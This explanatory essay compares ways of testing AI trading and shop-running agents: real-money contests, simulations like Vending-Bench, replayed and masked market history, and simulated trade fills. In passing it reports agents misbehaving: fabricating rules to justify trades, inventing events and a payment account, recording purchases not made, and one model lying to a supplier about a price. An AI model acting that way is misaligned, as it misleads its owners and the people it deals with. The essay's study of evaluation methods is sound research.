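Nof1 put $320,000 into Season 1.5, which began on 19 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models competed in four contests, with $10,000 each per contest. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) describes a baseline contest with news and memory, a second that emphasised protecting capital, a third in which the models could see their rivals' results, and a fourth that required high leverage in every trade.

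Nof1 advertised the season as trading in US equities. According to Sina, the models traded tokens that track technology stocks and the Nasdaq index, on a platform whose liquidity and settlement rules differ from those of an ordinary brokerage account. Although the money was real, the results may not fully carry over to an agent buying actual Nvidia shares.

ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the models lost about a third of the money and that only six of the 32 accounts made a profit. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% on 158 trades in the contest with visible rivals. Qwen, given the same prompt as Grok, made 1,418 trades, compared with only 43 in the whole of the first season. Qwen still used high leverage and Claude still tended to bet on rising prices, but the number of trades evidently depended on the market, the prompt or the new data, so an owner could not have relied on Qwen to keep trading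 rarely.

A smaller contest ended similarly. In its newsletter, *In the Arena*, Recall, a company that runs such contests, describes giving fourteen model instances real capital to trade a single asset. It concluded that the models "aren't ready to trade your money unsupervised", although some were good at recognising a crash.

In the Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor republished, Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, similarly says that a model needs a sophisticated scaffold and data platform to have even a chance of making money. Nof1 plans to add web search and longer reasoning in Season 2, which had not begun by late November 2026. Public contests could also miss profitable agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, expects anyone who has one to keep quiet about it.

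### DX Terminal Pro

The organiser supplied the money in Alpha Arena, but in DX Terminal Pro 3,505 users put their own ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, into accounts run by agents. The event lasted 21 days, from 26 February to 18 March 2026, and every agent used the same model, Qwen3-235B. Users could adjust five sliders for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification, and could write instructions in ordinary language, but only the agent could choose what to buy or sell. About every five minutes, the agent decided whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

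The agents traded 12 memecoins that the organisers had created for the event. Memecoins are tokens whose value depends mostly on attention. From time to time, the token with the lowest market value was eliminated, and its holders received the leading token as compensation.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports a median return multiple of 0.492, so the typical account lost about half its money. Only 16.2% of accounts finished in profit. Yet users as a group deposited 4,984 ether and withdrew 4,589, which is 92%. This share could be so much higher than the median because the larger accounts did much better than the smaller ones, or because some users withdrew ether that their agents had never spent, but the totals don't show which.

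Fees were unusually high, at 2.3% of every swap, so about 30 swaps of an entire balance would halve it even if prices never moved. The event produced around 300,000 transactions, or 86 per account, though most agents would have traded only part of their balance each time. A ledger could have charged the same fee, but reproducing the prices would have been much harder, because the agents made up most of the market and often rushed to buy the same token at the same time.

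The results give some evidence that careful users matter. Barton and colleagues report that users whose instructions set exit conditions or changed specific parameters made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Among 87 owners who used the sliders and the strategy form but never the chat, 41% made a profit. These groups weren't randomized, so the careful users may have differed in other ways, such as trading less. It's also unclear whether real money made them careful. The same team's earlier play-money version attracted about 3,500 people, and comparing the instructions in the two events would be more informative on this question than the profit figures.

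The testers took care before the launch, revising the prompt 24 times in about three weeks. They designed the accounts so that the agent's side could submit swaps but couldn't withdraw money or change the user's settings, and software checked each order against limits on size and slippage. Of the transactions that passed these checks, 99.9% went through. That is a good result for the whole system, but it leaves out the orders that the checks rejected, so it shows little about how reliable the model would be without the checks.

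The team found most of the failures it describes in test runs and replays, before any of this money was at stake. At one point, agents justified 57% of their decisions to sell with invented rules, such as a nonexistent "Rule A". The team rewrote the prompt to say that past decisions were not precedents, and the rate fell to 3%. In another test, moving a sentence about fees from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first raised the share of reasoning traces that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%.

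In one test, a token called DOGPANTS was about to be eliminated, and its price crashed. The agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holders were due compensation and might have done better by waiting. When the team explained the compensation before showing the crash, agents in the affected group increased the share of their capital they invested from 42.9% to 78.0%.

These are good reasons to test the whole system, including its prompt and software, over many decisions, but they aren't reasons to use real money. However, the live event did show that one of the repairs was incomplete. Fabrications accompanied 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% by the end of the three weeks. The earlier 3% covered only decisions to sell, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a user who relied on the test result would probably have expected fewer fabrications.

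### Project Vend and the shops that followed

In 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, set the prices and took requests from employees over Slack. Its customers paid real money, but it had no real suppliers. Anthropic explains that the email tool couldn't send actual emails, and that Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

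The shop lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius bought a large stock of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. This caused the steepest fall in its balance. Customers also talked it into handing out discount codes and giving away items, including a cube. When a customer questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers, Claudius announced that it would end the discounts, but brought them back within days.

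The designer of a closed simulation probably wouldn't have thought of the tungsten craze. The discounts depended on people who wanted the goods and enjoyed testing the agent's limits. A simulated customer can haggle, but it has nothing to gain from a free cube. Another mistake depended on the building. Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that had it for free, even after a customer pointed this out.

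Other failures depended much less on real-world conditions. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. A scripted message could have tested how the agent handled such an offer. For a time, the agent also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented.

The strangest episode began on 31 March, when Claudius invented a conversation about restocking. It later said it had visited the Simpsons' home address to sign a contract, and promised to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Long simulations could presumably produce similar behavior, but here real employees had to deal with it, and Claudius repeatedly emailed Anthropic's security staff.

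The business did better in the second phase. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, gave the agent software for keeping customer records, and opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weekly losses became rare, and The Decoder describes the business as profitable. A second agent acted as chief executive, and discounts fell by about 80%. But Anthropic kept changing the set-up as the business ran, without a clear boundary between the phases, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better models, better tools or more locations. Anthropic still saw a wide gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one.

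Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of larger businesses. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two of them. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an agent named Luna hired two full-time workers. The other business, a café in Sweden, passed a labour inspection. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, so their wages don't depend on Luna's judgement. The article gives no sales or profits for either business, so it is better evidence of what agents can organise than of how much they can earn.

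Around 25 journalists at *Fortune* tested another of the company's agents, Vendo, before a conference in June 2026. They asked it to buy supplies for attendees, then tried to make it fail. Vendo turned down requests for firearms and marijuana, and wasn't fooled by a forged letter on hotel stationery that invoked senior staff. It had more trouble when dozens of ordinary requests arrived at once, losing track of several orders and recording purchases it hadn't made. It ordered everything in a rush the night before, and the goods barely arrived in time.

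A simulation could also send an agent dozens of requests at once, but the conference showed, independently of the agent's records, whether the supplies had arrived by morning. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told *Fortune* that he doubted humans could do much better than the agent running Anthropic's vending machine. He also admitted that Vendo becomes overwhelmed when it has to handle many things at once, a serious limitation for a shopkeeper.

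### Single runs with small sums

One objection is that each of these tests was run only once, under conditions nobody can recreate, with sums too small to matter to a large firm. Real money may have made them more expensive and newsworthy but no more informative.

For returns, this is mostly right. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) backtested random trading on Alpha Arena's assets with similar leverage and frequency. Random trades matched the best model's mid-contest profit about 10% of the time. At that rate, at least one of six independent random traders would do as well about 47% of the time. Ross saw no sign that any model had beaten chance by the end of the contest. Nof1 itself lists the small sample and short period among the contest's flaws.

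Season 1.5 had 32 accounts, but they provide weaker evidence than 32 separate tests would, because they all traded related assets during the same two weeks. Other contests add a little evidence. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 market contests and found that the median model made money in only two, though he considers most of the contests too short and noisy for firm conclusions.

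Tests are much easier to repeat with fictional money. The DX Terminal Pro team ran its next system mainly on paper accounts of $10,000 at live prices, and used only a small amount of real capital. Barton and colleagues found that identical prompt templates still produced a spread of about $3,500 in profit and loss. Without comparing results from identical templates, a tester could easily mistake luck for a better prompt.

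The objection about small sums depends on the size of the market. A $67,000 position is tiny in Bitcoin trading, so Alpha Arena could reveal very little about market impact. DX Terminal Pro's individual accounts may have been small too, but together they made up most of the trading in 12 new tokens. Real trades were much more informative there because each purchase changed the prices that other agents saw.

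The reply is weakest for unexpected failures. One free tungsten cube is enough to show that customers can talk an agent into giving away stock, even if estimating how often this happens takes many more trials. Real money can also make a result easier to trust. A tester can quietly rerun a fictional test until it produces a good score, whereas Hyperliquid's public records would make it harder to hide a losing account. A tester using fictional money could get much of the same benefit by publishing each decision before its outcome is known.

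But a failure in a real-money test doesn't prove that the money exposed it. Project Vend tested real customers, real goods and real payments together, so its results don't separate their effects. The customers and goods explain the tungsten cubes better than the payments do. Petersson himself advises large companies to have an AI run a "shadow copy" alongside the actual business to find out where the AI fails. This is a fictional-money test if the copy's decisions are only recorded in a ledger.

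## The case for closed simulations and replayed history

A shadow copy of a business encounters only the events that happen while it runs. If no supplier cheats and no market crashes in those weeks, the owner learns nothing about how the agent would handle such events. Testers can write a cheating supplier and a market crash into a closed simulation, or choose a year with a crash for a backtest. With either method, they can rerun the test with one thing changed, and they don't have to wait long for results. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, ran a model three times through 27 months of Chinese stock trading in at most three days.

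A live feed can miss events like the crash of 2020, when an S&P 500 fund lost a third of its value in 23 trading days. None of the live stock tests of 2025 and 2026 included a fall that deep. When Wang replayed 2020, the agents had an average of 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak on 19 February and 14% at its low on 23 March. They still had only 42% in stocks at the end of June, although the market had regained most of its losses. The agents had sold near the bottom and bought back late. Look-ahead leakage can't easily explain this, because a model that remembered the recovery would have had a reason to keep its shares.

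Repeating a test also shows how much of a score is luck. When two of Wang's runs differed only in the random seed (a number that fixes the chance elements of a run), with the same model and period, they ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In the 2026 period, the average returns of the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart. A tester with a live feed could run several copies of an agent at once to see how much its choices vary, but all the copies would go through the same market.

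Wang also changed one line of a prompt at a time. In one test, Wang added a rule telling GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or investors were avoiding risk. Compared with runs on the same period and seed without the rule, the rule lowered the share of money in stocks by 30.3 percentage points and the maximum drawdown by 9.4 points, and the share in stocks fell in all six pairs. An owner could run both prompts side by side on a live feed, but might wait months for a market in which the rule had any effect.

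### A simulated year of business

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) is the main closed simulation of a business. It reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model failed in some. In those runs, the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order, or entered a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovered. These failures didn't coincide with the model's context window filling up, so a simple shortage of memory is an unlikely cause. Running each model only once could have missed the problem.

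The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the agent $500 and 365 simulated days. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers and orders by email. Goods arrive at a storage facility, and the agent moves them to the vending machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count.

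In the simulation, some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try a bait and switch. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Andon Labs added these problems after running real vending machines, so the simulation is useful partly because of tests with real money. But testers can't control when real suppliers misbehave, while every agent in the simulation has to deal with difficult ones.

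The table combines the leaderboard from September 2026 with three scores from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Margin | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ±$1,074 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Not listed | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ±$2,094 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ±$1,181 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Not listed | 6 |
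| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ±$1,338 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Not listed | 6 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ±$1,604 | 5 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 is probably real, because it is about twice the larger of their margins of error. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are only $245 apart, much less than either margin, so another five runs could easily change their order. Even the best models could earn far more. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. The estimate does not come from a person playing the game.

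A simulation also lets testers watch an agent behave badly without harming anyone. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda, then told a competing supplier it was paying $1.00. The competitor matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Testers can check either condition because they have the full record.

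An agent can become good at the simulator without becoming good at business. The designers decided how customers respond to prices, and an agent that works out their formula may earn more than it would from real people. Andon Labs now also runs a real-money test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models come up with their own businesses and compete for actual profit. In early December 2026, eight of the businesses it listed had made 11 sales between them, and all eight were losing money, for a total loss of $1,142. These results suggest that the simulation's scores are a poor guide to whether an agent can find customers, since the simulation supplies them. They don't show that the scores are wrong, because starting a business is a different task from stocking a machine, and some of these businesses may have been only days old.

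### Replaying the past to a model that may remember it

Replayed history avoids invented customers and prices, but it suffers from look-ahead leakage. *StockBench* deals with this by using recent data. It gave each model $100,000 to trade 20 large Dow Jones stocks from 3 March to 30 June 2025, and averaged the results of three runs.

Returns ranged from −2.8% to 2.5%. A portfolio that held all 20 stocks in equal amounts and never traded gained 0.4%. Eight of the 13 models beat it, although the paper's abstract describes most of them as struggling to do so. The variation between repeated runs is a reason not to give the ranking much weight. Kimi-K2, which ranked first on a combined measure of return and risk, had an average return of 1.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points between runs. The returns of the eight models that beat the passive portfolio were all within 1.4 points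 of one another.

The same variation makes it hard to tell what changing a single factor does. When the team removed the news, Kimi-K2's return fell from 1.9% to 1.4%. They concluded that news helps, but a difference of half a point could easily be chance. Even with 18 pairs of runs, Wang's test of removing headlines couldn't rule out an effect of about three points in either direction. Replay lets a tester isolate one factor, but measuring a small effect still takes many runs.

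Newer models may have been trained on data that was too recent for older ones to have seen. Of the six models Wang tested in 2026, four have training cutoffs after the end of June 2025, so they may have read about the whole StockBench period. The team promised to keep updating the data, which would solve the problem for each new generation of models. But scores from the old and new periods wouldn't be comparable unless someone reran the old models, assuming their developers still offered them.

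The period must also be short enough to fit between the latest training cutoff and the present. This matters because rankings depend heavily on market conditions. In a separate comparison, GPT-OSS-120B came last during the downturn of January to April 2025 and first during the upturn of May to August. Every agent did worse than the passive portfolio in the first period and better in the second. Covering both kinds of market in one test may require including earlier months that are in the models' training data.

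Zhu and colleagues instead try to stop the model from recognising the past. Their benchmark, KTD-Fin, covers the stocks in China's CSI 300 index from January 2024 to April 2026. The software replaces each company's ticker with an alias such as "asset_0006" and each date with a day number. When the agent looks up an alias, the software fetches the real stock's data and hides the name again before replying. The agent still sees the real returns and volatility figures.

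To test whether the masking worked, the researchers asked ten models to identify the stock and the date in 200 cases of masked data. The best model had the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model identified both the stock (in five guesses) and the date (to within seven trading days) in more than 1.5% of cases.

Hiding the stock names clearly changed what one model, Step-3.5-Flash, wrote. With real names visible, it recommended the distiller Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader", although the test supplied only prices, trading volumes and figures derived from them. With the names hidden, it wrote about returns and volatility. When it was given only a list of stocks and no data, it traded and lost 0.16% if the list used real names, but kept its cash if the list used aliases.

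But hiding names and dates had little effect on the model's returns. With tools for looking up prices, its median return was −2.1% when both were visible and −1.8% when both were hidden. Zhu and colleagues ran the other nine models only with everything hidden, so it's unclear whether memory would have helped any of them. Wang's results also suggest that a model can remember a period without being able to profit from it. GPT-5.6 Luna recalled the stock movements of 2022 well, yet its forecasts were no better when it could see the companies' names. A different task or prompt might lead it to use more of that memory.

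A longer test also leaves more data for working out where a return came from. Zhu and colleagues split each day's return into three parts:

$$R_t = f_t + \sum_k X_{k,t}\,\lambda_{k,t} + \alpha_t$$

Here *R* is the portfolio's return on day *t*, and *f* is the return common to all the stocks. *X* measures how far the portfolio leans towards style *k*, such as holding recent winners or volatile stocks, and *λ* is that style's return that day. The remainder, *α*, comes from the agent's choice of individual stocks.

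GPT-5.5 had the second-highest total return of the ten models, at 61.3%, against 36.9% for the index. In the split, which adds daily returns instead of compounding them, the common return contributed 40.0 points and styles 11.8, while its choice of stocks subtracted 14.9. Nine of the ten models lost money through their choice of stocks, and the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7, gained just 0.2 points. Wang found something similar in US stocks, where none of 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. A tester could split returns the same way in a live test, but 548 trading days provide much more data than the 50 days of LiveTradeBench.

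KTD-Fin will also become outdated, though more slowly than StockBench. The ten models that failed to identify the stocks were current in the first half of 2026. A later model trained on more price data might recognise a stock from its returns alone, so testers would have to repeat the check for every new model. The method is also hard to extend to news. Zhu and colleagues left news out, and an article about record liquor sales would reveal Kweichow Moutai's identity whatever its alias. Wang hides companies' names, best-known people and products in headlines, but a model could still recognise a distinctive event.

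An agent with real money will also know which companies it is buying, so a masked test puts it in a situation it won't face in use. In 43 pairs of Wang's runs, agents that could see company names earned returns 1.3 points higher on average, and they were more exposed to the market in 38 of the pairs. An owner who relied on the masked runs would underestimate how much risk the agent takes.

A replay's own code can also leak future information to the agent, and repeatability helps detect this. Wang's software plays back a model's replies from a recorded run on copies of the market in which everything after a chosen day is random. If anything the agent saw before that day changes, information from the future must have reached it. Wang planted 48 leaks to test this check. With fixed cut-off days, it missed 12, all in the 2026 period, because the agent made no decisions on those cut-off days.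 When Wang moved the cut-offs to decision days, the check caught all 48.

### Capturing live situations and replaying them later

The team behind DX Terminal Pro combined live data with replay. Its later system, which ran agents mostly on paper accounts at live prices, recorded what the agents saw at each decision. Barton and colleagues took 416 situations from seven days of these records and, in June 2026, gave them to Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen3.7.

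They scored each decision by its regret, or how far it fell short of the best achievable result in that situation. After they limited the influence of extreme values, the three models' regret ranged from 263.27 to 264.37 basis points. The gap is about a hundredth of a percentage point, and the models' uncertainty intervals overlapped, so the test found no clear difference between them.

In a second test, the team removed the option of doing nothing and gave each model the same situation three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset, or whether it bet on a rise or a fall, in 35% of cases. The two Qwen models did so in about 90% to 95%. Barton and colleagues point out that a strategy written in ordinary language often permits more than one action, so a changed choice isn't necessarily a mistake.

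The three models tied at roughly the level of chance. Their choices ranked between the 48.6th and 50.8th percentile of the available options, where random picks would average the 50th. Claude Fable 5 was more consistent, which would make its behaviour easier for an owner to predict, but its choices were still no better than chance.

The method is more valuable than this particular result. The team saved situations from a real market, so it could ask a model the same question three times, which is how it discovered the difference in consistency. A single paper account records one decision at each moment and can't show that the agent would have done the opposite on another attempt. If an agent makes an odd trade on a live feed, its owner can also use the saved situation to test a fix by changing the prompt and presenting the same moment again.

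However, a model's choice in one replayed situation doesn't affect the next, so the test can't show whether an agent would recover from a bad trade or make it worse. The situations also came from accounts run by other agents, most of them using Qwen3.7-Plus, and Claude Fable 5 might never have got into the same positions. Barton and colleagues accept that the replay gives no evidence about live profits. They plan to repeat it whenever a new model comes out, but they will need new situations because the training data of a model trained after June 2026 may cover that week.

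### Markets made only of models

Unlike a replayed market, a closed simulation can react to the agent, but it needs other traders, and language models are a convenient way to supply them. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM TRADING*, tested whether models trade like people. They used a classic experiment in which human traders often produce a bubble and a crash even though they can work out the asset's value.

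Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash, and trading lasts for 30 periods. In each period, a share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1, with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. At the end, traders receive 14 units for each share. The share's fundamental value is the average dividend divided by the interest rate:

$$\frac{0.7}{0.05} = 14$$

A share pays an average dividend of 0.7 per period and pays back 14 at the end. Fourteen units of cash also earn 0.7 in interest per period, so paying more than 14 for a share makes sense only for someone who enjoys risk or expects to resell it at a higher price.

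Henning and colleagues compared markets of 20 copies of the same model with 19 human markets. They report the mean squared distance between the price and 14, and its square root gives a typical distance in units of cash. This distance was about 21 for the average human price, about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 0.9 for GPT-4o, and about 5 for GPT-3.5, the worst of the six models. They also ran three markets that mixed all six models. The price stayed close to 14 in two of them, and the third had a bubble with a lower peak than in the human markets. The models' trading strategies varied less than people's did.

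If a tester filled a simulated stock market with models like these, the market's crashes would probably be too mild. An agent could pass the test without ever facing a crowd of people paying far more than a share is worth, and its owner would trust it too much. Henning and colleagues therefore warn against substituting model-only markets for human data.

The six models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. The experiment is also well known. Economists have published results from such markets since the 1980s, and the models' training data may include the idea that sensible traders stick to the fundamental value. This kind of leakage can affect a closed simulation even when all its prices are new.

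Models don't always trade calmly, either. In DX Terminal Pro, where every agent ran on the same model, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same memecoin within one hour on 1 March 2026. Memecoins pay no dividends, so the agents had no simple way to calculate what a token was worth, and they were also following instructions from human users. A simulated market of models might therefore be too stable or too prone to herding, depending on what they trade. Before relying on such a simulation, a tester would need to compare the models with human traders in the same market, as Henning and colleagues did.

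## How closely fictional trades match real ones

A fictional-money test uses real market prices but simulates the trades, so its results depend partly on how accurate the simulation is.

Many researchers say little about how they account for trading costs. Xu and colleagues reviewed trading studies and found 14 for which these costs were relevant. Seven gave partial information about them and seven gave none. The review cites a reproduction of TradingAgents, a system in which several language models act as the staff of a trading firm. The reproduction had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

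### What the tester has to simulate

An exchange has two prices, the lowest that a seller will accept and the highest that a buyer will pay, and the gap between them is the spread. An immediate buyer pays the seller's price, and an immediate seller gets the buyer's price, which is lower. A ledger that uses the midpoint for both saves the agent half the spread on every trade.

The price can also move while the agent is processing. In the paper-trading stage of their cryptocurrency study, Yu, Zhou and colleagues measured an average delay between decision and execution of 18.6 seconds for conventional machine-learning methods and 522.9 seconds (almost nine minutes) for agents that combine a language model with a memory of past trades. A ledger that uses the price at the moment of decision doesn't account for this delay.

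A large order may exceed the amount on offer. A simulator can account for this by capping each fill at a share of the volume that real traders exchanged in the same interval, then cancelling the rest of the order or leaving it open. Fees are easier to simulate because exchanges publish them.

Perpetual futures add the complication of funding, the regular payments between holders. When the contract costs more than the asset itself, people who have bet on a rise generally pay those who have bet on a fall. If the ledger leaves funding out during such a period, bets on a rise look more profitable than they were.

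The other complication is forced liquidation. A trader with leverage *L* puts up 1/*L* of the position's value as collateral. The exchange closes the position when the remaining collateral falls below a set fraction of the position's current value, the maintenance margin *m*. For a bet on a rise, this happens after the price has fallen by

$$d = \frac{1/L - m}{1 - m}$$

With fivefold leverage and a maintenance margin of 10%, the exchange closes the position once the price has fallen 11.1%. With a maintenance margin of 0.4%, the position stays open until the price has fallen 19.7%. If the price drops 15% and then recovers, a trader loses most of the collateral under the 10% margin but may end up with a profit under the 0.4% margin.

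### One trade under two rules

Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, combines several of these costs in one formula:

$$p^{\text{exec}} = p\left(1 \pm \left[\frac{s}{2} + s_0 + \kappa\,\frac{q}{V} + \lambda v\right]\right)$$

*p* is the market price when the order arrives, and the sign is plus for a purchase and minus for a sale. The spread is *s*, and *s*₀ is a fixed allowance for slippage. The third term is market impact, which grows with the quantity filled, *q*, as a share of the volume traded, *V*. The last term makes fills worse in volatile markets. It depends on *v*, the difference between the interval's highest and lowest prices as a fraction of the price.

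Suppose an agent decides to buy 200 units of a perpetual future at $100 and sells them a day later at $103. Under an ideal rule, the whole order fills at those prices with no costs, and the agent makes $600.

Suppose the price has reached $100.20 by the time the order arrives. Real traders exchange 15,000 units in that interval, and the tester caps fills at 1% of volume, so the agent gets 150 units and the software cancels the other 50. The spread is 0.10%, the slippage allowance is 0.02%, *κ* is 0.15, *λ* is 0.1 and the price range is 1%. The bracket comes to 0.05% + 0.02% + 0.15% + 0.10% = 0.32%, so the agent pays $100.52 per unit. The next day, the price falls from $103 to $102.90 before the sale goes through, and after the same 0.32% adjustment the agent receives $102.57 per unit. Fees are 0.05% each way, and funding costs 0.03% for the day.

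| | Ideal rule | Realistic rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 200 | 150 |
| Purchase price | $100.00 | $100.52 |
| Sale price | $103.00 | $102.57 |
| Profit before fees and funding | $600 | $308 |
| Fees | $0 | $15 |
| Funding | $0 | $5 |
| Final profit | $600 | $288 |

The realistic rule cuts the profit by more than half. The biggest cause is the 50 missing units, which would have earned $150. The 0.32% adjustments cost another $97 and the delays cost $45. A tester who charged only the exchange's fees would therefore have missed most of the difference.

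If the price had instead fallen to $97, with the same delays and costs, the agent would have lost $600 under the ideal rule and about $609 under the realistic one. The two losses are close because the smaller position would have offset nearly all of the extra costs.

### When the fill rule changes the winner

If realistic fills reduced every agent's return by the same amount, a tester could assume ideal fills and still rank the agents correctly. Xue's experiment tests whether the ranking holds. Five language models and seven classical strategies, such as buying and holding, traded on identical synthetic price paths under six sets of execution rules. The most favorable set filled every order immediately and in full, while the least favorable delayed orders by three intervals, widened the spread and capped fills more tightly.

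Xue ranked the 12 by Sharpe ratio under each set of rules and measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau. Without ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where *C* is the number of pairs that keep their order and *D* is the number that swap. Twelve strategies make 66 pairs. In a calm market, switching from near-ideal fills to the default realistic rule gave a tau of 0.82, which means that about six pairs swapped. In a volatile market, tau was 0.21, and about 26 pairs swapped.

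In the volatile market, the top five under near-ideal fills were all classical strategies. Under the default fill rule, four of the top five were language models. GLM-5 rose from sixth to first and DeepSeek V4 Pro from ninth to second, while a strategy that spreads risk evenly across assets fell from first to sixth. Whether language models appeared to beat simple strategies therefore depended on a simulator setting.

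This is an extreme case, as Xue acknowledges. The test had only two assets and 12 decisions, and many of the scores were close. The 95% intervals also overlap, at 0.00 to 0.52 for the volatile market and 0.48 to 0.94 for the calm one. On a slightly smaller board of 11 strategies, agreement in the volatile market rose from 0.24 with two assets to 0.85 with ten. When the seven classical strategies traded at real historical prices for exchange-traded funds and Bitcoin, agreement was between 0.71 and 0.90. The fill rule is most likely to determine the winner when a test is short, has few assets and produces close scores. Agent Market Arena, for instance, reported its results one asset at a time.

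Rankings by total return were more stable, with an agreement of 0.70 in the volatile market, compared with 0.21 for rankings by Sharpe ratio. A Sharpe ratio depends on volatility as well as return, and with only 12 returns, a delay that shifts one gain or loss can noticeably change the volatility estimate.

The language models' prompts included their current holdings, so the new rule could also have changed their decisions. Xue checked this on a board of nine strategies. The agreement was 0.44 when the models decided afresh and 0.56 when Xue replayed their original decisions under the new rule, so different fills alone were enough to reorder the board.

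A ranking of strategies that assumes ideal trade execution is hard to correct afterwards. Each strategy's fill rate and slippage explained less than 2% of the variation in how far it moved in the ranking, so Xue recommends rerunning the whole comparison under at least one other plausible execution rule.

Another of Xue's papers, *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), reports a much larger effect on returns. A rule-based agent traded the S&P 500 index, Bitcoin and Ether once a week at historical prices from May 2021 to May 2026. It gained 96.5% with ideal fills and 13.6% with realistic ones, compared with 14.3% for buying and holding with realistic fills. The agent used no language model, so different answers to the same prompt can't explain the change.

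But the drop of 83 percentage points isn't a good estimate of the real cost of weekly trading. The simulator rejected 62 of the agent's orders and 68 of the buy-and-hold portfolio's, which is odd for a strategy that should buy once and wait. Real exchanges probably wouldn't reject so many orders for such heavily traded assets. Xue also doesn't report the buy-and-hold portfolio's return with ideal fills, so it's unclear how far ahead of it the agent would have been under that rule.

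On synthetic prices, realistic fills reduced returns much less. The same agent's average return fell from 48.6% to 42.3%, still well above the 25.7% from buying and holding. Harsher execution can also raise returns by chance. In a 40-hour test with 51 stocks, a longer delay turned a 1.4% loss into a 2.0% gain.

### The same methods with real money

Both of Xue's experiments compare one simulation with another. Finding out which simulation is closest to reality requires sending real orders. Yu, Zhou and colleagues tested 32 methods in a backtest on 2025 data, 14 in the exchange OKX's practice environment from 4 June to 21 September 2026, and four with real orders from 24 August to 21 September. The study covered ten large cryptocurrencies, but some methods traded only one of them.

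Most methods' results reversed between the first two stages, the 2025 backtest and 2026 paper trading. All eight machine-learning methods that reached paper trading had made money in the backtest, with a median return of 36.0%, but only two made money in paper trading, where the median was −9.8%. The other six methods, mostly language models and agents, all lost money in the backtest and all made money in paper trading.

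The methods did badly in paper trading mainly because the market was different, not because the backtest's fills were unrealistic. The team also ran a backtest over the same months as the paper trading, and the median for the eight machine-learning methods was −17.4%. Changing the dates therefore lowered the median by about 53 percentage points, and changing from a backtest to paper trading raised it by about eight.

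The settings for the language models also changed. Qwen lost 68.6% in the 2025 backtest with tenfold leverage on Bitcoin alone, then gained 37.8% in paper trading with twofold leverage and strict limits on the size of each position. Comparing the two returns therefore reveals very little about fills.

The four weeks of real trading are more useful because all three stages ran over the same days. The four methods were the language model Qwen 3.6 Max Preview and three conventional machine learning models. LSTM is a neural network for sequences, TRA switches between several predictors to suit different market patterns, and XGBoost combines many decision trees. The table shows returns in percent and annualised alpha in percentage points.

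| Method | Return: backtest | Return: paper | Return: real | Alpha: backtest | Alpha: paper | Alpha: real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | −2.25 | −0.48 | −0.33 | −54.89 | −107.36 | −90.88 |
| TRA | −9.21 | −10.82 | −14.74 | −160.46 | −235.95 | −284.03 |
| XGBoost | −3.60 | 0.34 | −0.79 | −9.51 | −52.32 | −57.90 |
| Qwen | 6.18 | 10.10 | 3.72 | −0.63 | 15.80 | −28.10 |

Alpha here is Jensen's alpha:

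$$\alpha = R_p - \left[R_f + \beta\,(R_m - R_f)\right]$$

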